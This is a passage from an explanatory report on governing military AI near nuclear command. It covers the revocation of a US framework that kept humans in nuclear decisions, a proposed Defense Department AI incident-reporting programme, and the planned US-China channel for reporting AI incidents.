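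Governments also lack a common definition of human control, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. One state might take the term to mean that an analyst reads every source, and another that a president gives the final order. Outsiders could hardly verify either, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo can't show whether an analyst opened the original intercept.

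### What the United States revoked

Until June 2026, the American framework came closest to covering the whole chain. It banned agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use, and specifically addressed AI and intelligence reports. Trump's memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework.

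Revoking the framework may have removed little protection. Strategic Command may have kept its own policy, and Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days that could contain nuclear rules. The three senators who called for an investigation of the ship report criticised the revocation, but the report circulated in the spring, probably before the revocation. If so, the framework was formally in force and didn't prevent the error. But a public rule gives an analyst something to cite when a superior wants a report sent at once, and outsiders can't tell whether anything has replaced the framework.

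Congress may add a more practical safeguard, a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents across the Defense Department. On 22 July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would set it up, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could cover false summaries and give the department a count of near misses, which it now lacks. It might not cover the CIA, and it would work only if people reported their own mistakes. Eight days before the House vote, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version of the bill. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put firm limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

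### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which could indirectly improve the tools that analysts use if the tests covered summaries.

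An article in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. It describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures can help a government that wants to explain an accident, but they can't prevent a deliberate attack.

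The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the term to cover cyberattacks that cause serious harm and AI agents that break into computer systems. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A false sentence in an intelligence report might not qualify, even if it had led one side to move aircraft.

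Chinese and American experts have suggested more specific rules. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines around nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In the same article, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks Beijing's leaders may need days to agree on a response before anyone answers a call.

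Even if both sides answered the channel, it would help only after someone had found the error. A government that believes a false report does not know it has an AI incident to announce, because the report looks like a discovery about the other side. In spring 2026, Washington could have asked Beijing about the ship's cargo, but it could not have warned of a chatbot's mistake until its own officials had found it.
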